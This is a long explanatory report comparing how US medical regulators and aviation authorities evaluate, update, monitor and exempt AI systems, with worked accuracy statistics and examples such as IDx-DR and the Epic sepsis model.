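| Half take the IDx-DR test | 437 |
| All take the IDx-DR test at a routine appointment | 874 |

Most of the possible gain comes from reaching more people, which seems achievable for at least some groups. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* cites the randomised ACCESS trial, in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed eye screening to 100%.

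The comparison is rough, because the studies of specialists involved different patients. It also leaves out other diseases. The IDx-DR trial included 11 people with a possible sign of glaucoma, and the device gave six of them a negative result because it tests only for retinopathy. A patient who skips a specialist's examination after a negative result could therefore have another eye disease that goes undetected. Detecting retinopathy can save a patient's sight only if the patient then sees a specialist and gets treatment, and the trial did not track whether patients did so.

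### Measured error rates and development rigour

The FDA approved IDx-DR with a measured error rate that aviation regulators would never allow for a function whose errors could destroy an aircraft. The FDA asked whether patients would be better off with the device, even with its errors. Under aircraft rules, a function's usefulness cannot justify a higher error rate.

Medicine can rely on trial results partly because the error rates it accepts are large enough to measure. The IDx-DR trial needed only 198 patients with the disease to estimate sensitivity to within about five percentage points. No feasible test could measure the much lower rate that aviation accepts for catastrophic failure conditions, so aviation has to rely much more on how developers produced the software.

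IDx did have to show the FDA how it had developed its product, by submitting a hazard analysis, traceable requirements, and tests of individual units and the whole system. These resemble parts of DO-178C, but they mainly supported the trial. The FDA didn't need to decide whether IDx's training process would guarantee an accurate model, because the trial measured the finished model's accuracy in clinics. The trial also tested the camera, the instructions and the use of the device by inexperienced operators, any of which could have caused errors.

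Most medical errors also affect one patient at a time, and there is often time to correct them, but the total can still be large. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's report that more than 1,000 clinics use IDx-DR. If 1,000 clinics each tested 500 patients a year and a fifth had the disease, the software would miss about 12,600 cases a year. An accident investigator might call that a disaster, but a doctor would also want to know how many of the 100,000 cases would have been found without the software.

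One weakness of the medical approach is that a device could pass with good average performance and still do badly for a small group of patients. Aircraft makers usually can't discount uncommon conditions this way.

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the manufacturer of IDx-DR takes on some contractual liability that would otherwise fall on clinicians when the device makes an error. This arrangement is exceptional, and almost the reverse of software contracts that leave customers to check every output.

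### What later devices had to show

Once IDx-DR had created a new type of device, later products could use the 510(k) route. They still had to meet the special controls, which require clinical data on accuracy with a confidence interval for every measure. The maker must also show how much the results vary with the operator and the camera. It may not treat several pictures of one patient as independent without a good reason.

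The evidence for these products varied widely. For version 2.3 of IDx-DR, the maker ran the new software on data from the original trial. According to Innolitics, sensitivity rose from 87.4% to 87.7%, specificity rose from 89.5% to 90.1%, and the share of patients who received an answer fell from 96.4% to 95.2%. For another update, which the FDA cleared in June 2021, the maker supplied no new clinical data. Innolitics reports that the maker relied on software tests and a study of whether untrained operators could use the new interface.

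In the clinical study of a rival product, AEYE-DS, 462 patients had usable results and 57 of them had the disease, according to Innolitics. That is a small number for estimating sensitivity. Even if the software had found all 57, its true miss rate could be as high as about one in 19 by the 3/p rule. By August 2026, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) had reported three prospective studies of AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total, in *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*.

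A prospective study enrols patients first and then collects their results, as the IDx-DR trial did. A retrospective study uses existing records, such as scans from a hospital archive. The FDA accepts retrospective evidence for many AI devices. US law allows it to require only the least burdensome evidence needed to reach a decision, and the FDA says it checks whether each study suits the device's intended use and technology.

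There are strong practical reasons to test scan-analysis software on stored scans. A fixed model normally gives the same output for a stored scan as it would have given on the day of the scan. If five women in every 1,000 at a screening clinic have breast cancer, a maker would have to enrol about 40,000 women to find 200 cases, roughly the number in the IDx-DR trial. It could instead select 200 scans with cancer and 600 without from an archive, and it might already know which of the women developed cancer later. The FDA allows makers to enrich test sets with diseased cases in this way because it is more efficient and less burdensome.

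Tests on archived images can't show how well new staff will take the pictures, how often the software will reject them, or whether doctors will trust a wrong answer. The archive may also lack certain kinds of records, for instance if the hospital deleted unclear scans. Such tests are therefore best suited to comparing two versions of a model on the same images, as with IDx-DR 2.3. Even then, the developers must not have studied the old version's mistakes on those images.

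### What cleared devices have shown

Several research teams have examined the public evidence for AI devices on the FDA's list. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers 691 devices the FDA had cleared by 2023.

| What the public information included | Devices out of 691 |
|---|---|
| Type of study | 368 (53.3%) |
| Number of patients or samples | 323 (46.7%) |
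| Some prospective data | 53 (7.7%) |
| Randomised clinical trial | 6 (0.9%) |
| Assessment of bias, such as by sex or age | 60 (8.7%) |
| Demographic characteristics of participants | 31 (4.5%) |

The median sample size was 300 among the summaries that gave one. If a quarter of 300 patients had the disease and the device detected 87% of those cases, the margin of error on its sensitivity would be about eight percentage points. A sample of that size may be enough to reject a poor device, but not to tell which of two good ones is better.

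*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) looked for trials linked to every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025, and found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 (2.5%). Only three trials had a main outcome that directly measured a benefit to patients, such as fewer deaths or serious illnesses. Nine of the 34 reported any results for subgroups. In radiology, which accounts for most AI devices, the study found trials for just three of 1,059.

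These figures are better evidence of what the public can see than of what the FDA saw. The FDA says its public summaries leave out most of the information makers may submit. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials mainly through links in those summaries, so they would have missed any trial a summary did not mention. They acknowledge that a lack of published evidence does not necessarily mean the FDA's review was poor. But a hospital choosing between two products usually has only the public information.

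Not every device needs a trial that measures patient outcomes. Software that measures the volume of a heart chamber may only have to match careful manual measurements, since doctors already know how to use the result. Even the IDx-DR trial would not count as a test of patient outcomes under Abulibdeh and colleagues' definition, because it measured accuracy, not whether fewer people went blind. The case for an outcome trial is much stronger when a device introduces a new decision. A program that predicts which patients will become seriously ill could be accurate and still help nobody if nurses ignore its warnings or have no useful treatment to offer.

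In October 2025, some in the industry petitioned the FDA to exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review under certain conditions. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI devices through 510(k) that year, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the FDA refused the petition in April 2026 because performance varies between devices, false results can cause harm, and monitoring after sale has limits. The FDA added that new devices still needed review even though it had cleared similar ones before.

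### The 2025 draft guidance

The FDA's draft *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, released in January 2025, proposes more detailed expectations for all devices with AI functions. The draft covers design, development and maintenance as well as the contents of an application, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025).

The FDA wants makers to explain how they kept their test data separate from their development data. Ideally the two sets come from different hospitals, so that a model can't score well just by recognising one hospital's scanner.

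Makers should also report performance for relevant subgroups, such as patients of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups, and for different sites and equipment. Suppose a device is tested on 1,000 tumours, 900 scanned on new machines and 100 on old ones. If it finds 840 of the first group and 60 of the second, its overall sensitivity is 90%, but a hospital with old machines would get only 60%.

Small subgroups limit what such figures can show. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on IDx-DR's accuracy, but only 12 of the 819 patients in the analysis were Asian. If the disease was as common among them as among the others, about three had it, too few to show whether the software works equally well for Asian people. To find out, a maker would have to deliberately recruit more Asian patients, as the trial did with patients who had high blood sugar.

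The draft's labelling advice would help buyers compare products. The FDA advises makers to tell users that the device uses AI, what information it needs, how well it performed and what its limits are. The draft includes an example of a model card, a short summary of this information in a standard layout. The agency also recommends a plan for monitoring performance after sale, because a hospital's patients and equipment may change.

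The FDA has been slow to finish the non-binding draft. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* puts the final version on the B-list, for documents the agency intends to publish "as resources permit". Another document on that list, about human factors, was final by July 2026, but public records show no final version of the AI guidance. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), its device centre's announcement log, lists none between late May and 24 September, and IntuitionLabs still described the document as a draft in October. Makers of retinal software already have to meet similar requirements under their special controls, but for many other devices the draft remains only a recommendation.

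Generative AI is as hard to fit into this system as it is into aviation's. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper that compares evaluating a generative device with assessing a doctor's competence. It suggests that a device should first take benchmark tests and then, even if it scores well, still need "clinical confirmation" that it works as intended. Comments on the paper closed on 19 October.

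## How does an approval stay valid when the model or its surroundings change?

A clinical study tests one version of a device under the conditions of the study, but AI companies keep improving their products, sometimes every few weeks. Requiring a new application for every update would delay fixes as well as faulty changes, while requiring none could soon leave doctors using a product that no regulator had examined. Even if the software stays the same, the evidence can go out of date because of distribution shift, where the data the device receives in use comes to differ from the data it was tested on.

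Most makers avoid part of the problem by not changing the model. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical AI devices on the market are generally locked. In the United States, makers can now also ask the FDA to approve certain changes in advance.

### Approving a change before anyone makes it

US law normally requires a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress made an exception for changes covered by a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) gives the details. This guidance is non-binding, and the agency reissued it in August 2025 with the same three parts.

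The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The FDA wants a short list of specific changes that the maker can test. Suitable changes include retraining on more data of the same kind, accepting images from more machines, and improving results for a group of patients the device already serves. The maker must say how often it expects to make changes and whether every hospital will get the same ones. The FDA will consider updates that software makes automatically, but suggests limiting how much they can change the device.

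The modification protocol explains how the maker will carry out and test each change, including the new data, the retraining, the performance tests and the release of the update. The maker chooses the measures, statistical tests and pass marks beforehand, and keeps the test cases away from the developers. If a change fails its test, the maker records the failure and does not release the change. The maker may repeat the test if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan, so a careless maker could find excuses to keep trying until a version passed.

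For each change, the impact assessment compares the changed device with the original and weighs the benefits and risks. It also considers the changes together, because changes that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination. Suppose one update makes a scan reader more sensitive and another lets it accept noisier images. Each might add a tolerable number of false alarms, but together they might add too many.

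### Retraining for a new scanner

Suppose the FDA has cleared a program that looks for tumours in scans from one type of scanner. The maker's plan allows it to retrain the program for a second type. The maker then tests the retrained program on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data.

| What the maker tests | Pass mark fixed beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours found on the new scanner | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval at least 80% | 264 of 300 (88%), lower end 84% |
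| Healthy scans cleared on the new scanner | Lower end at least 87% | 900 of 1,000 (90%), lower end 88% |
| Tumours found on the old scanner | Loss of no more than 5 percentage points, allowing for chance | 258 of 300, compared with 261 for the original version; loss of at most 3.5 points |

The last result assumes that the two versions disagree on only 15 tumours. The program passes all three tests, so the maker can release it, update the instructions and tell users what has changed. If the program had found only 250 of the 300 tumours (83%) on the new scanner, it would have failed, because the lower end of the interval would have been 79%.

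Other changes to the same program would fall outside the plan. The examples in the guidance suggest how the FDA would treat them:

| Change | New submission? |
|---|---|
| Retraining for the listed scanner, with all pass marks met | No |
| The same retraining, but with a different method of deciding which scans really show tumours | Yes, because the maker did not follow its protocol |
| Detecting a second disease in the same scans | Yes |
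| Giving results directly to patients instead of doctors | Yes |

The maker of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a lung disease, has used a plan of this kind to update it. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the sensitivity and specificity targets the maker had set for the original. The maker also had to show that the update was no worse than the previous version for subgroups of patients.

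Comparing each update only with the version before it can miss a gradual decline. If each update may lose two percentage points of sensitivity, five updates could lose ten without failing a test. The FDA therefore asks for comparisons with the original device as well as the latest version. Rivals that use the device as a predicate must also compare their products with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker later changed under its plan.

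Most new devices still come without a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found plans for 28 of 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology. Plans are probably rarer among older devices, because the law is recent. The European Union has no equivalent route. Its AI Act allows some predetermined changes without a new assessment, but Afdideh and colleagues note that it is still unclear which changes are too large to qualify.

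### Frozen models in aircraft

Aviation regulators are starting with models that do not change in service. Under DO-178C, developers give every version of the software its own identifier and keep everything they need to rebuild it exactly. Before changing the software, they work out what the change could affect and which tests they must repeat.

This analysis saves a lot of work on conventional software. If a programmer rewords a message to the crew, engineers can often show that the height calculation is unaffected. But retraining a neural network may change almost every weight, so the developer would have to repeat nearly all the performance tests. If the developer only moves the model to a new computer, the evidence about the training data still holds, but the developer must recheck the model's speed, memory use and accuracy.

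EASA's concept papers also ask applicants to decide which data the system will record in service and how they will use it to check that the system remains safe. For a landing camera, engineers could compare the model's position estimates with those from other instruments, and might learn within hours that a new kind of runway light causes errors. They could then train a better version, but the aircraft would keep flying with the old one, perhaps under new restrictions, until the regulator accepted the change.

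### Models that another company runs

A device maker has less control if it uses a model that runs on another company's computers. Providers usually give each version a fixed name, and some also offer a general name that always refers to the newest version. A device maker would need to use the fixed name, since its product could otherwise change whenever the provider releases a new version.

A model's behaviour can change even when its name stays the same, because the provider can change the software and hardware that run it. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving systems, not in the models themselves, made some of Claude's answers worse. A customer who had chosen a specific version could still have received the worse answers.

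Providers also retire old models. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The FDA took a median of 142 days to authorise AI devices that year. A device maker that received 60 days' notice and applied that day to use a replacement could have had no authorised product for about 12 weeks, even if it needed no time for testing.

A change control plan might not help a maker who wants to replace a model. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that these plans do not allow unrestricted replacement. The maker would also struggle to write a protocol for a successor that does not exist yet.

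Before relying on a hosted model, a device maker would therefore need a contract that keeps one version available for as long as hospitals use the device and gives notice of any change to the systems around the model. Ordinary commercial terms offer little of this. The maker would also have to keep its own record of the instructions it sends to the model, run the same test cases regularly to check for changes, and decide what the device should do when the service is down. If the model's weights were downloadable, the maker could keep a copy in case the model was retired, but would then have to run it reliably itself.

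### Recalls after approval

Recalls give some idea of how often approved devices turn out to have problems. A recall doesn't always remove a device from use, because the maker may be able to correct it with a software update. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) both matched the FDA's list of AI devices with recall records.

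| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
| Timing | 43% of recalls within a year of clearance | Median of 458 days after authorisation |
| Clinical evidence | Odds of recall 2.8 times as high without reported validation | 7.8% recalled without a clinical study, 2.6% with one |

Almost half of the recalls came in a device's first year, about double the share for all 510(k) devices, according to Lee and colleagues. The 182 recalls involved 60 devices, and only about 3.4% of all the AI devices studied had one within a year. Makers attributed 109 of the recalls to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function.

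The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA could not confirm the numbers in this study, but Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern. Both results are consistent with clinical studies catching faults before sale, but neither proves it, because a company that pays for a clinical study may also be more careful in other ways.

The type of device also matters. In the study by Ren and colleagues, makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware, but only 2.1% of software-only products. Many recalls may therefore have had little to do with AI. In a statistical model that accounted for such differences, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems was 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The ranges of uncertainty overlapped almost completely, so the advantage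 of a clinical study may be much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

Recall counts also depend on who is looking for faults. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly. More hospitals may also use these companies' products, which would give more people the chance to notice a fault.

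### Why incident reports miss model errors

Makers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 such reports, linked to a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports (63%). This does not necessarily mean that they are unusually dangerous, because the database does not record how often people use each device, and their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

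None of the 943 reports included the location of the event, and almost a third had no date. An investigator would need both to find out whether a model had begun to fail at one hospital or after one update. Both reports classed as deaths indicated that the device was not responsible.

The categories that makers assign to reports can mislead too. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, had an AI model reclassify 1,841 reports from their written descriptions. People who reviewed a sample of the disagreements usually preferred the model's category to the maker's. Many reports that makers had filed under "poor quality image" described a broken ultrasound probe, so a count of image problems would have suggested a software fault where the hardware had failed.

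Better forms would not fully solve the problem, because some model errors show up only across many cases. Babic and colleagues describe a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the prediction may still have been reasonable. If the device gives the same prediction to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly wrong, but a doctor who sees just one of those patients has no malfunction to report. A gradual loss of accuracy is not a reportable event either.

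### Waiting for the true outcome

To notice such a decline, someone has to compare the device's results with what was really wrong with the patients. Suppose a hospital screens 1,000 women a month, of whom five have breast cancer, and its software normally finds 87% of cancers. After a change of scanner, the software finds only 77%. The number of cancers the hospital must check to have an 80% chance of noticing the drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, is:

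n = (1.96 × √(0.87 × 0.13) + 0.84 × √(0.77 × 0.23))² / (0.87 − 0.77)² ≈ 103

The hospital sees five cancers a month, so it needs about 21 months to see 103. It also has to wait for the missed ones to be found, perhaps at the next screening or when a patient notices a lump. If that takes a year, the hospital will discover the problem after about 33 months, by which time the software will have missed about 16 more cancers than it should have. Some of those women may have gone to another hospital, and the first might never learn that their cancers were missed.

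Checking more often does not help much. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends monthly reviews for routine monitoring, with minimum sample sizes, which are essential here. If the hospital raised an alarm whenever the software missed at least two cancers in a month, it would have a false alarm about every eight months. After the drop, it would still raise no alarm in two months out of three.

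Twenty hospitals of this size could together collect 103 cancers in about a month, though they would still have to wait a year for the missed ones to come to light. Pooling works well if an update has made the software worse everywhere. But if only one hospital has the new scanner, the group's average falls by just half a percentage point, and detecting that would take about 36,000 cancers, or 30 years of data. The maker therefore has to examine each site and each type of equipment separately, which again leaves few cancers to count in each.

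A hospital can get an earlier warning by monitoring the model's inputs, because it does not have to wait for diagnoses. Afdideh and colleagues tested this on intensive-care records from two hospitals. Their program compared 34 measurements in each new batch of patients with earlier data from the first hospital. With batches of 500 patients, it flagged every batch from the second hospital and none from the first. Smaller batches were harder to tell apart.

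Such an alarm shows that the patients or measurements have changed, but not whether the model has become less accurate. The program also can't detect a change in how the measurements relate to the disease, for example if a new treatment changes the outcomes of patients with the same test results.

The hospital could also watch the software's outputs, such as the share of scans it flags. A sudden rise from 10% to 15% would be obvious within a month. But the drop in the screening example would lower that share by only 0.05 percentage points, because so few of the women have cancer. To find missed tumours sooner, the hospital could pay radiologists to recheck scans the software had cleared, though this would use up some of the time the software was meant to save.

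In September 2025, the FDA asked companies, hospitals and the public how they deal with these problems, including what they measure, what leads them to investigate further and how they respond when performance declines. Its *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that tests on stored data and fixed benchmarks "are not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". Comments closed on 1 December 2025, and the FDA stressed that the request was not a draft of new rules.

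The limits of monitoring were also one reason the FDA refused the radiology exemption in April 2026. In October 2026, Afdideh and colleagues wrote that neither US nor European rules specify which measurements should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version, or how large a decline is acceptable. For now, each maker has to propose its own triggers and limits, and a hospital that buys from several makers may have to work with different ones for each.

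## How does AI without safety approval come to be used in safety-relevant work?

The rules on approval, updates and incident reports apply to medical software only if the law counts it as a device. Much of the AI that doctors and patients use falls outside that definition, and aircraft engineers can use AI tools that no authority has examined. This is often legal and sometimes sensible, but it means an error can reach a patient or an aircraft when no one outside the company has checked how often such errors happen.

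### The same model under different rules

The FDA regulates a product according to its intended use, which is largely what the maker says it is for. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points out that the agency regulates medical devices, not generative AI as such. A company could therefore sell one language model in six products and face different rules for each.

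| What the maker sells it for | Position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Drafting letters and appointment reminders | General software, no FDA review |
| Giving users wellness tips based on their glucose readings | Wellness product, usually no FDA review |
| Listing guideline treatments for asthma, for a doctor to choose from | Exempt decision support |
| Recommending one antibiotic to a doctor, when only one is suitable | Device, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the rules |
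| Warning a nurse that a patient may have sepsis | Device |
| Telling a patient how much insulin to take | Device |

One example from the wellness category is the generative AI feature that Dexcom, a glucose-sensor company, added to its over-the-counter sensors in 2024. Dexcom said the feature needed no FDA submission, according to MedTech Dive. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on wellness products that measure blood glucose, blood pressure or oxygen, provided they meet certain conditions.

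A maker can't avoid review with a disclaimer alone. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* (2026) warns that advertising claims, references to a disease or functions meant for urgent decisions can bring a low-risk product under FDA oversight. But a nurse who types a patient's symptoms into a general chatbot may get the same warning that a regulated sepsis product would give, even though the chatbot's maker never sold it for that purpose. The FDA does not currently oversee such chatbots.

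Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, says most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. This reduces the risk to patients if the company narrows what the tool is used for, but not if it only rewrites the sales material.

### When decision support needs no review

In December 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support, meaning software that helps with medical decisions, from the legal definition of a device. The software has to meet four criteria:

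1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or signals or patterns from monitoring equipment.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives one recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

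Software that analyses a CT scan fails the first criterion, but software that uses the radiologist's written report can pass. A single laboratory glucose result counts as medical information, while a stream of sensor readings counts as a pattern. Software that gives patients even simple advice fails the third criterion.

The FDA changed its interpretation of these criteria in January 2026 without seeking public comment, according to National Law Review (2026). The criteria are set by statute and did not change. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) recounts that critics of the 2022 interpretation had argued that the FDA was imposing conditions with no basis in the law.

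The biggest change in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list. Such software still fails the third criterion, so it is legally a device. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria. This policy can cover a single risk score, according to the transcript of a public briefing, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026).

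The FDA also moved urgency from the third criterion to the fourth, on the grounds that a doctor who must act at once has no time to review the software's reasoning. The new leniency excuses only failures of the third criterion, so it doesn't cover urgent software. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can qualify for this leniency. The FDA would still regulate the program as a device if it instead predicted a heart attack in the next 24 hours and left the doctor too little time to check its reasoning.

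An exempt product needs no application, so its maker is the first to judge whether the product qualifies. The maker can ask the FDA for a ruling. If it doesn't, nobody outside the company may ever check whether the one treatment the product recommended was the only appropriate one.

The fourth criterion is the hardest to apply to language models. The FDA says a model may qualify if it lets the professional sufficiently review the basis for its recommendations. A doctor can look up a guideline that the model cites, but will find it harder to notice a treatment that the model left out. The agency recommends that makers describe their data, methods and test results in plain language. It says some makers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations, but gives no specific advice on what such a test should show. The exemption therefore depends on users catching errors, even though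 automation bias makes them worse at it, and makers don't routinely have to measure how many errors users catch.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

A tool for predicting sepsis had already spread through hospitals without outside review. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic, a leading supplier of electronic health records in the United States, developed a model that calculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from data in the record. Hundreds of hospitals added it to software they already used, with little independent evidence of its accuracy.

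*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays (7%). The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, a threshold within the range Epic recommended.

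| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 |

sensitivity = 843 / 2,552 = 33%

share of alerts that were correct = 843 / 6,971 = 12%

The model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, yet it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the sepsis cases it flagged, and it picked up only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one for every 38 alerts. The model classified about 80% of stays correctly, whereas a program that never raised an alert would have classified about 93% correctly.

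Wong and colleagues also measured the model's discrimination, which is how often it gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63 in Michigan.

Epic replied that the researchers had not done the local tuning it expects before a hospital uses the model. The objection has some merit for the alert figures, because a hospital can choose a different threshold. But changing the threshold would not have improved the model's discrimination, which is its ability to tell the two groups apart.

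In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, which doctors place only once they suspect an infection. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it.

The FDA now lists sepsis alerts as an example of device software because they support urgent decisions. The agency can review such products, as it showed in 2024 when it authorised another company's sepsis software through the De Novo route.

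### Language models in clinics and at home

General-purpose language models reach far more people than the sepsis model did. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness. In an American Medical Association survey, 66% of US doctors said they used some kind of AI in their work in 2024, up from 38% the year before. They often used it for notes and other paperwork. Some people use chatbots for mental health support, and an expert told an FDA advisory committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists.

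Whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI device depends on how the term is defined. A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive, some time after August 2026, that the agency had not authorised any. But in December 2025 it cleared the app UpDoc, which its maker calls the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing large language models". UpDoc gives people with type 2 diabetes insulin instructions that follow a plan set by their clinician, according to FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* explains that the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm determines the dose. Both statements can be true if the department counts only devices in which the generated output performs the medical function.

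Other products are close to the same boundary. In September 2026, the FDA cleared chest X-ray software that its maker had adapted from a foundation model, a large model trained for general use. The software detects and locates abnormalities (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). Software that drafts whole radiology reports has so far received only a "breakthrough" designation, which Harrison.ai announced in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA during review, but not permission to sell.

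In a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA is also letting some companies skip advance authorisation while they collect data from real patients. One participant, Limbic, uses an AI voice agent to provide cognitive behavioural therapy by phone.

Studies of error and harm give mixed results, and they mostly tested models that companies have since replaced. *First, Do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases in which primary-care doctors had asked a specialist for advice. The worst models' recommendations could have caused severe harm in about 22% of cases. About three-quarters of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to suggest a necessary test. Omissions are the errors a reviewing doctor is least likely to notice. But the best models did better on safety than the generalist doctors in the comparison.

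Patients may get less from a model than its test scores suggest. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description. People who consulted the same models identified one in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their usual methods, such as a search engine. Some users left out important symptoms, and others overlooked a correct suggestion. Newer models may ask better questions, but only a test with real users can show whether people using them then do as well as the models alone.

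Trained staff in a well-designed system can do better. *AI-Based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A language model checked clinicians' notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no significant difference in patient outcomes. OpenAI, whose model the clinics used, helped run the study.

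In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggests judging the risk of a generative product by how independently it acts and by what happens if someone relies on a wrong answer. Advice about poison ivy would rank low, and advice about whether to go to hospital with chest pain would rank high. Innolitics adds that a reminder to "talk to your doctor" would not make a firm instruction count as less directive. The same product could rank higher if it is for patients rather than doctors, because patients are less able to spot mistakes.

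The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which advises device makers, strongly supports this because early studies are expensive and test only one version. Monitoring works well for frequent errors that reviewers can spot in a transcript, but badly for missed diagnoses, which may take years to discover.

Formal rules may take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on medical AI in 2019 and the main guidance years later. The agency's new discussion paper, on generative AI, leaves open which generative products are devices. Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

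### Tools that never fly

In aviation, AI can affect safety without being installed in an aircraft. Companies are exploring it for flight operations support, predictive maintenance and the analysis of safety data. At the September 2026 conference of aviation directors, EASA proposed that such a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Qualification is evidence that a tool is dependable enough for its job. Under the proposal, an organisation that relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk.

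DO-178C already has a similar rule for software tools. The principle would separate likely uses of AI roughly as follows:

| Task | Qualification may be unnecessary | Qualification needed |
|---|---|---|
| Writing aircraft software | Engineers review and test the code as if a person had written it | The AI also decides whether the code passes |
| Predicting wear in an engine | Mechanics still carry out every scheduled inspection | The airline skips inspections when the AI predicts no wear |
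| Proving a program correct | A separate, trusted program checks every step of the proof | Engineers accept the AI's statement that the program is correct |

As with medical devices, the same model can fall on either side of the line. EASA's line depends on what the organisation does with the output, whereas the FDA's depends largely on what the maker intends. EASA's approach is harder to evade by changing sales material, but it requires an inspector to look at how people actually work.

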